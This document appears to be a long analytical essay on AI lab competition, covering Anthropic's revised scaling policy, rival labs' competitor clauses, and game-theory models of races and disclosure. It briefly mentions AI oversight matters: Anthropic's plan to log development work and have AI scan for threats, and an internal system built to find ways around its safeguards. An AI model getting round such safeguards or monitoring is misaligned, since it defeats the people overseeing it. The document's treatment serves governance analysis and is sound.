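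Kaplan also criticised loss as a measure because a lab can make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, so a limit based on loss would be easy to cheat. Loss also doesn't reflect the effects of later training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's figures put GPT-4o and o1 at nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but at 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Labs under a limit on pretraining would therefore do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Even so, Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute.

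A rival thus found serious problems with a proposed safety limit less than two weeks after seeing it, and used the proposer's own models to explain one of them. That is a benefit of openness. The exchange is weaker evidence for the race to the top, because Anthropic had several reasons to reply. It had a stake in which measure the industry adopted, and people it listens to were asking for its figures. Publishing may also have done it little harm, since both curves show a company making progress, which would not embarrass it in front of investors. And because each lab measured its models on private code, neither had to let anyone check its numbers.

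The most useful thing rivals could learn from OpenAI's curve was probably that pretraining still yields gains. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures on the day they came out as confirmation of this from a closed lab. A company that had moved its money into reinforcement learning because it thought pretraining had stalled would have a reason to move some back. The chart also included an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so rivals could see that OpenAI had already gone further than its products showed.

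Rivals could learn less from the exact numbers. Loss depends on the test text and on how a lab divides text into fragments, so a rival that scored 0.76 on its own code would not know whether its model matched OpenAI's. The curve does not show what data or methods produced the improvement, and its shape may be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden steepening is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He also reports that OpenAI admits it tested on only a small amount of text.

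Much of the story was also public already. The forum user gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that people in the industry commonly believed OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the curve bends at about that time. Well-informed competitors probably knew the outline, and the curve gave them sizes and dates. The public and most officials learned far more from it, and Christiano's estimate relies on that difference. Investors also learned far more, and a curve that bends sharply downwards gives them a reason to invest.

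## The case that rivalry sets the pace whatever a single lab does

Investors had many reasons to fund AI before OpenAI published its loss curve. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the US stock market depended on AI by July 2026, and the data centres and chips behind it were the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. People who think rivalry sets the pace doubt that one launch date or system card matters much compared with sums this large. Labs that have paid for chips will use them, and a lab that holds back a model doesn't stop its competitors from training theirs. American labs and officials also fear that China would take the lead if US companies slowed down alone.

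Axios compares the rivalry between AI labs to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed down together, but any lab that slows down alone loses out.

How much a lone pause achieves depends on the size of the lab's lead. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead and stops work for six. If its rival carries on at the same speed, the next advance arrives three months late, and the rival makes it. With a lead of L months and a pause of D months, the delay is:

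delay to the frontier = the smaller of L and D

A lab that waits longer than L loses its position without gaining anyone more time. This reasoning leaves out rivals' reactions, which formal models of races are meant to capture. Even if rivalry sets the pace, a pause by the leader could gain some time, but with US companies only a few months apart, it would be a few months at most. Amodei thinks the world gained about that much when Anthropic held back Claude.

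### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic built this argument into its safety framework in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions required the company to have certain safeguards in place before it trained or deployed models with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Many readers took this to mean Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did.

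In the new policy, Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, which could rise if a careful developer paused alone and lost its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for, so it weakened its promise based on a forecast about its competitors.

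In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with rivalry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards in the old policy. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

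A lab with no competitors would face both of these problems, and the old policy would have required it to pause. Rivalry explains only why Anthropic was unwilling to pause.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it used the exception, Anthropic would also have made the case to the US government for regulation.

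In Williams and Freund's view, the main change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others were careless. Its existing safeguards stayed in place, but it no longer unilaterally promises to protect its weights against theft by states. It also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would explain in detail how it had made the risks acceptable.

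### What replaced it

Some of Anthropic's new plans don't depend on what competitors do. For example, once AI can automate research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with every developer making a strong argument that no outsider, staff member or model could cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are not firm commitments, and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

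The risk reports make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is creating high risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that others would create that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to seek regulation. If that justification plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

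Appendix A contains the commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
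- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The promise to delay while in the lead resembles a lone pause, because Anthropic would use its lead for safety work and delay only until the lead ran out. But the appendix has a large gap, since neither promise to delay applies if one careless competitor is close behind. People who think rivalry sets the pace expect that situation.

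A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research. It could do so by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if it saw or expected progress at twice the normal rate and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. For instance, if computing power and algorithms each normally improved threefold in a year, normal progress would be ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years of that progress into one, a gain of about 81-fold.

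In November 2026, shortly before going public, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, it had written in a system card that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. METR, which had unusual access for an outside group, also had trouble judging this. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

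Anthropic may therefore expect to have a highly capable model soon. It would have to delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor was about to build one, and such evidence is hard to imagine when its rivals are a few months behind.

The new policy may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit that it had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had a reason not to declare this under the old policy, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. But Anthropic made the declaration in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

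Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it clarified that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to, which Anthropic (2026) described as already true of version 3.0. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December. Among other changes, version 3.4 narrowed the research threshold. Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as met if AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it down equally.

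### Competitor clauses at other labs

OpenAI had added a clause about competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a model with "Critical" capabilities also needs safeguards during development. But if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

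Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out. The check on overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because a second dangerous model may add little risk once a rival has released the first. The promise to stay more protective sets a minimum level of protection, but that level depends on the least careful lab.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it designated a model as Critical for the first time, and its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 announcement.

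Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, defines danger partly by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival's model already made the same outcome possible, Meta could conclude that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

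These clauses are easier to use for lowering safeguards than for raising them. Everyone can see when a rival releases a dangerous model, so OpenAI would know when its clause applied. Anthropic can keep its promises to delay only if it knows what its competitors are about to build and how well they have protected it. Without that knowledge, it can say the conditions have not been met. People who think rivalry sets the pace therefore have their own reason to want openness, since labs can't match each other's restraint unless they can see it.

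### What lab employees say

In July 2026, employees of competing labs made a similar argument in a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

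A list of signatories copied on the first day had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, forum post, *Pacing the Frontier*). By early August there were 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026). They included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

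Signatories were still a small minority of the labs' staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were more likely to sign, and a little under half of the signatures came from Anthropic, whose policy already rested on the same argument.

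The signatories know the pressure first-hand, so the statement is good evidence that many insiders feel unable to slow down alone. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because signing required little of them and left the next step to the government. The statement also suggests that the labs' problem may be easier than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab would keep racing even if it knew that the others had stopped. If a lab would gladly slow down once it was sure its rivals were doing the same, it mainly needs a way to check on them.

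### What would count against the argument

Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding risk reports or roadmaps. Many of these companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Anthropic says its example encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This suggests that one lab's choices do influence others, at least in what they promise.

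The competitor clauses fit that pattern, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs within six months of Anthropic widening its exception in October 2024. But the labs may instead have been responding to the same pressure. OpenAI's rewrite is a better test. Williams and Freund will have been right if OpenAI drops promised safeguards and cites Anthropic's reasoning.

A defender can fairly reply that a lab gives up much more by copying a pause than by copying a document. But Anthropic also behaves as if disclosure could change the pace. It said it heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have commercial reasons to keep such details secret anyway, but if its explanation is accurate, what one lab publishes can affect the pace.

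A single lab can also affect its rivals through governments. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software. Axios reports that this pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. The government later suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and, according to Nolan, forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because that model had similar capabilities. Anthropic could not have delayed OpenAI by itself, but its disclosure helped bring in the government, which could. Williams and Freund, writing about the lost promise to pause, argue that an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to solve the collective problem.

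The argument is also convenient for the companies that make it, since any lab can say that stopping would only help someone worse. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning publicly about uncontrollable AI while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage (Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). The claim about investors is Tegmark's own, and even if it is true, the companies' argument could still be correct.

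Appendix A offers a way to check Anthropic's sincerity. If the company ever had a clear lead with a highly capable model and went ahead without a strong safety argument, competition could not have been its real reason. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead.

Testing this argument requires a lab to slow down alone. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). By September it was preparing to release Astra, its strongest model yet, so the pause did not obviously stop it from competing. But Astra may have finished training before the pause began, which would make this a weak test.

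Anthropic began a clearer test of the argument in November 2026, when it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If a less careful rival uses those weeks to take the lead and keep it, the argument will look stronger. If Anthropic stays level with its rivals, it could evidently have shown at least that much restraint before without falling behind.

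## What models of races say about information

Whether one lab's restraint slows the others depends partly on what they know about it. Economists and AI researchers have studied such questions with game theory, working out what each competitor would do given assumptions about what it wants and knows. Their models reach different conclusions about whether information makes a race safer, largely because they deal with different kinds of information. A lab may cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, but may feel able to slow down if it learns that the rival has done so. A safety warning helps defenders but hints at the sender's progress, and a published method lets other labs catch up.

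### Knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models build on it.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. Here e measures the enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

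Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose full safety. Cutting safety by a small amount ε would raise a team's chance of winning by ε/2, but it would also add a risk of ε in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut.

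If each team knows only its own capability x, it wins with probability x − s and then succeeds with probability s. It therefore chooses s to maximize s(x − s), which gives s = x/2. Weak teams take large risks, but they win only against even weaker ones.

If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them, Δ, determines the leader's safety:

leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader chose more safety than this, the follower would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it, despite the added risk. When the gap is small, the leader must therefore choose very little safety to stay ahead. The table gives the risk of disaster for two pairs of teams and the average over all possible pairs.

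| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Capabilities 1.5 and 0.5 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Full information makes the race much more dangerous when teams are closely matched and completely safe when one team is far ahead. Leading AI labs are a few months apart, so they look more like closely matched teams.

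The result partly depends on how much the teams mind losing. When e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, public information is safer, with an average risk of 67% if both capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

Labs might be able to reduce enmity by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the game a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If every firm pledged half and valued the donations as highly as its own profits, the effective enmity would halve. In the closely matched pair, the leader's safety would then rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The effect shrinks if firms value donations less than their own profits, as most would.

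Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the top score always wins, so the smallest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k is a competitor's capability minus its safety, competitor i beats competitor j with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 95% when m is 30.

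In their main example, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6, that is, when small leads usually decide the winner. Below that, luck matters more than a slightly higher score, so competitors who know they are closely matched gain little by cutting corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed the buildup.

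The launch of the Sputnik satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, had the opposite effect. Each country already knew the other had a satellite programme, but the launch showed Americans how far the Soviet one had got. President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American project, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. A model release is closer to this case, since rival labs also know about each other's programmes and learn from a release how well they are going.

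These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues use one case for each combination of gap (large or small) and information (public or private). They classify the missile race as private and the space race as public, although both began with a Soviet announcement and the United States hurried in both.

It is also unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology refines an existing one, as most frontier models do. But several labs sell similar models at the same time, so a lab that launches second can still do well. Without an estimate of m, we can't tell from this model whether publishing capability results makes AI labs less careful.

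### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

In both models, each competitor chooses its safety level once, so nobody can respond to a rival's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and finds that secrecy makes restraint harder.

Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. They can avoid this by "pacing", with both developing at speed g and staying level with safety research. But a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, so each is tempted to go faster.

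Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, after a delay of length L. A firm that breaks the pace can run at full speed for that long before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of L × (1 − g). If safety research moves at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and the delay is six months, the firm gains a lead of three months of full-speed work. Its rival can then start racing too, but the first firm keeps its lead.

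How much this matters depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes once capabilities are ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. In the simplest case, where the hazard is constant:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays so well that pacing fails however short the delay.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough.
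- At (1 − g)α or above, pacing can last whatever the delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that could do it secretly.

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Pacing can continue with a delay of up to 0.09 time units at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. The time units are arbitrary, but the longest tolerable delay is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when racing is dangerous enough that both firms prefer pacing, but still tempting to a firm that expects not to be caught.

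Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. Such disclosure would help with the weakness in Anthropic's promises to delay, which depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic may never get. An evaluator might also be able to confirm that a lab has kept to an agreed pace without publishing how capable its models are. Rivals would then get the reassurance they need without the detailed comparison that leads closely matched teams to neglect safety in Armstrong's game.

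Transparency makes restraint possible in this model but doesn't guarantee it. However long the delay is, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race because each expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper on firms that can stop for good, that more transparency can do harm. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Faster detection removes that danger, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting until its rival has stopped. When firms are moderately confident that their rivals are rational, a partial improvement in transparency can therefore undo an arrangement under which both would have stopped at once, though a further improvement restores it.

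Both papers assume that firms know how dangerous the technology is, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that they can see how far safety research has come. Real labs disagree about both, so a speed that one lab considers safe might seem reckless to another.

### Warnings that also reveal progress

A lab that finds a dangerous capability in its own model can warn others so that they can prepare. But the warning also suggests that the lab has a strong model. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview prompted *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), which models this problem.

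The model has two labs and a group of outside defenders. Lab A privately knows whether it has reached an advanced stage of research. It also knows whether its tests have produced verifiable evidence of a danger. If they have, it can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves that the danger is real but does not directly reveal A's progress. Defenders respond to the warning, for instance by patching software. Lab B sees whether A has published a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up.

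Speeding up is worth more to B if A is advanced, because B then has a lead to catch up with while the market is still open. Let v_H be the value of speeding up if A is advanced and v_L the value if it is not. Speeding up costs c, plus an extra h if B knows that the danger is real. B breaks even if the probability that A is advanced equals

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

If v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 2, then u is 0.4. B speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that A is advanced.

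Lab A gains b from warning and loses k, where k varies randomly between 0 and C. If Lab B speeds up, A loses K_H when A is advanced and K_L when it isn't. K_H is larger because an advanced lab has a more valuable lead to lose.

The result depends on q, the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced labs. If q is no greater than u, B never speeds up after a warning. If q > u, it speeds up after a share x of warnings:

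x = b/b†, up to a maximum of 1

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

Suppose q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 3, K_L = 1 and C = 10. The threshold b† is then 3 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2)/0.2 = 4.6. The table covers 1,000 dangerous findings, 600 of them at advanced labs.

| | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from advanced labs | 42 | 63 | 120 |
| Warnings from other labs | 63 | 94 | 160 |
| Share of warnings after which the rival speeds up | 43% | 65% | 100% |
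| Times the rival speeds up | 45 | 102 | 280 |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 40% | 40% | 43% |

B speeds up after only some warnings, as the case b = 2 shows. If B always sped up after a warning, an advanced lab would lose 3 by warning and gain at most 2, so it would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a lab that wasn't advanced, and B would have no reason to hurry. If B never sped up, both kinds of lab would warn equally often, so B would put the chance that the sender was advanced at 60% and would want to speed up. B is indifferent between speeding up and not when it puts that chance at exactly 40%.

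If a government raised b from 2 to 3 by paying labs to report dangers, the number of warnings would rise by 50%, but B would speed up more than twice as often. B's belief about the senders wouldn't change. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see more of them from the same mix of advanced and less advanced senders, and could easily miss that the race had become faster.

If A had to publish every dangerous finding, B would speed up every time, because it would know that 60% of those findings came from advanced labs, which is above its 40% threshold. Advanced labs could no longer protect their lead by staying silent.

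Labs do better in this model if they can also warn defenders privately. Suppose b is 3 for a public warning and 2.7 for a confidential one, which reaches fewer defenders. About half of the advanced labs that report then do so confidentially, while labs that aren't advanced still report publicly. B speeds up after only 10% of public warnings, down from 65%. Labs report 278 of the 1,000 dangers instead of 157, and B speeds up 19 times instead of 102. B's belief after a public warning stays at 40%, because if it fell any lower, B would stop reacting and advanced labs would return to public warnings.

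This depends on the channel staying confidential. If B learned of the reports, they would have the same effect as public warnings. A confidential channel can also do worse if it replaces public warnings altogether and reaches too few defenders.

### When a warning still makes everyone safer

A warning can reduce the risk of an accident even if it makes a rival hurry. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce this risk if the lab sending them gains only a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Preparing a warning takes resources and sending it may shrink the lab's lead, so the lab will warn only if it expects defenders to remove more risk than the rival adds.

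The guarantee fails when a lab has other reasons to warn, such as a subsidy or publicity. Suppose each warning lets defenders cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival who speeds up raises it by 5. Warnings then reduce risk only if the rival speeds up after fewer than 60% of them. In the example above, each warning lowers the risk by about 0.8 points at b = 2 and raises it by about 0.3 points at b = 3.

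Some reward can still help when a lab would suffer little from an accident and so has too little reason to warn. In that case, Ding finds that a limited subsidy minimises the risk. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti also found a moderate subsidy for disclosure best in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, which instead models firms competing to be first to invest in a risky project.

If the benefit of warning is no greater than K_L, there is also an equilibrium in which no lab warns. Because B would not expect a warning, it could take one as proof that its rival is advanced, and speed up. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile, because labs that aren't advanced have more to gain from warning, and B should realise this.

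Real labs rarely meet the condition for Ding's guarantee. A warning can impress customers and investors, and OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Labs also often publish test scores with their warnings, so rivals don't have to infer progress from the warnings alone. In Ding's terms, a lab that wanted to warn without speeding up the race would leave out the scores and give technical details to defenders in private.

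### When news of a lead discourages rivals

In Ding's model, lab B hurries because it can still catch up. Ding points out that if lab A's lead were insurmountable, news of A's progress would discourage B, so advanced labs would have a reason to announce their progress.

Ding discusses two other 2026 papers in which disclosure can deter a rival. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing progress discourages a competitor from continuing its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that show both that something is feasible and that the firm announcing it has a larger lead. Evidence of feasibility encourages rivals but evidence of a larger lead discourages them, and firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

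Kocourek's earlier paper, *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, found that a firm has a reason to reveal a breakthrough only if research is expensive and its rival has not already revealed one. When research is expensive, a rival saves more money by quitting, so bad news about its chances is more likely to make it quit.

Frontier AI research is extremely expensive, so an announcement could deter a company that has yet to spend the money, like the hypothetical $10 billion challenger in the argument over Claude 3. A leading lab that has already paid for its chips saves much less by giving up, and it is usually only months behind, so it is more likely to behave like Ding's Lab B. The same announcement could therefore make the closest rivals hurry and keep new ones out.

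### Publishing the research itself

The discussion so far concerns what labs learn about each other. When a lab publishes its methods, rivals also become more capable, which changes the incentives. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that if every lab published its capability findings at once, they would all slow down.

Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. But a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

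A racing lab gives too little weight to the danger, because it counts only its own share of the harm that its speed causes. It also wants to take the prize from its rivals. Gan expresses both effects as a hurdle, the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it:

- For a racing lab, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π.
- Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, it is r.

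N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much an early finish improves a lab's chance of winning. With three labs, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the racing hurdle is about 8.3% a month, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Most of the racing hurdle comes from the contest for the prize.

In the main calibration, racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best common rule cuts the research share to 0.06%, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. If a rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, takeoff would last 30 months and the risk would be 47%.

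If only one lab adopted the 0.06% share, its rivals would also slow somewhat, from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. People who think rivalry sets the pace might expect a smaller effect, but the lab would have to give up nearly all its capability research to achieve this one.

Immediate publication has the same effect on speed as the common rule, for two reasons. If every finding reaches all labs at once, no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps any of them win the prize. And because each lab's research moves all of them forward together, each lab takes account of all the danger its work adds.

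Gan's result is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found because the two models treat openness differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, teams learn how large the gap between them is but can't close it, so a closely matched follower can win only by taking more risk. In Gan's model, publication removes the gap.

Gan lists several ways real publication falls short of this. A delay gives the publishing lab a head start, private research lets labs compete again, and foreign rivals can use the findings too. A single lab that published its methods while others kept theirs secret would help its competitors. The result therefore supports an agreement among all labs to share everything, which no frontier lab has proposed. It gives little support to one lab's decision to release a detailed technical report.

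A partial exchange might be easier to arrange. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact between competing great powers in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the country behind it agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of leadership are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is of certain sizes.

Gan's numbers are much less reliable than the reasoning. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend the assumed 50% on research. The calculation shows how valuable speed would have to be for labs to race that fast, but it doesn't establish that they do. When Gan lowers the assumed risk from 75% to 25%, the racing hurdle falls from 33 to 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13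 months, no value of κ makes the 50% share an equilibrium.

Other numbers in Gan's model depend on the order in which its two distortions are removed. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%. Both figures are correct within the model, so neither measures how much competition contributes to the danger in the real industry.

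Gan's model leaves out the reactions that matter most for release decisions, and more data wouldn't change that, though it could improve some inputs, such as how much a head start is worth. Each lab in the model picks one research share and keeps it throughout the takeoff period, whatever its rivals announce. The 51-month difference between racing and the common rule is therefore an estimate of the effect of a binding limit on research, and it can't be used to predict how much a product launch or a system card would change the pace.

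## Whether rivals move faster after a release or announcement

Game theory can show when a lab would have reason to speed up after news of a rival, but the evidence on whether labs do so varies in quality. In one episode, a company published its own dated account. In others, the evidence is a leaked memo, statements from unnamed employees, or only the close timing of two launches.

### ChatGPT and Google's code red

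OpenAI may have launched ChatGPT in response to a rival. Forum writers had long suspected that OpenAI heard about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot in 2022, and four people familiar with the matter have since told reporters much the same. According to Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks later.

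The four people are anonymous and were describing events more than three years old, but their account is much better evidence than the forum speculation. If they are right, keeping the chatbot from the public gained Anthropic less time than it might have, because the chatbot still led its closest rival to move faster. Two weeks is far too short to train a frontier model, so Altman brought forward a product built on research that was already done.

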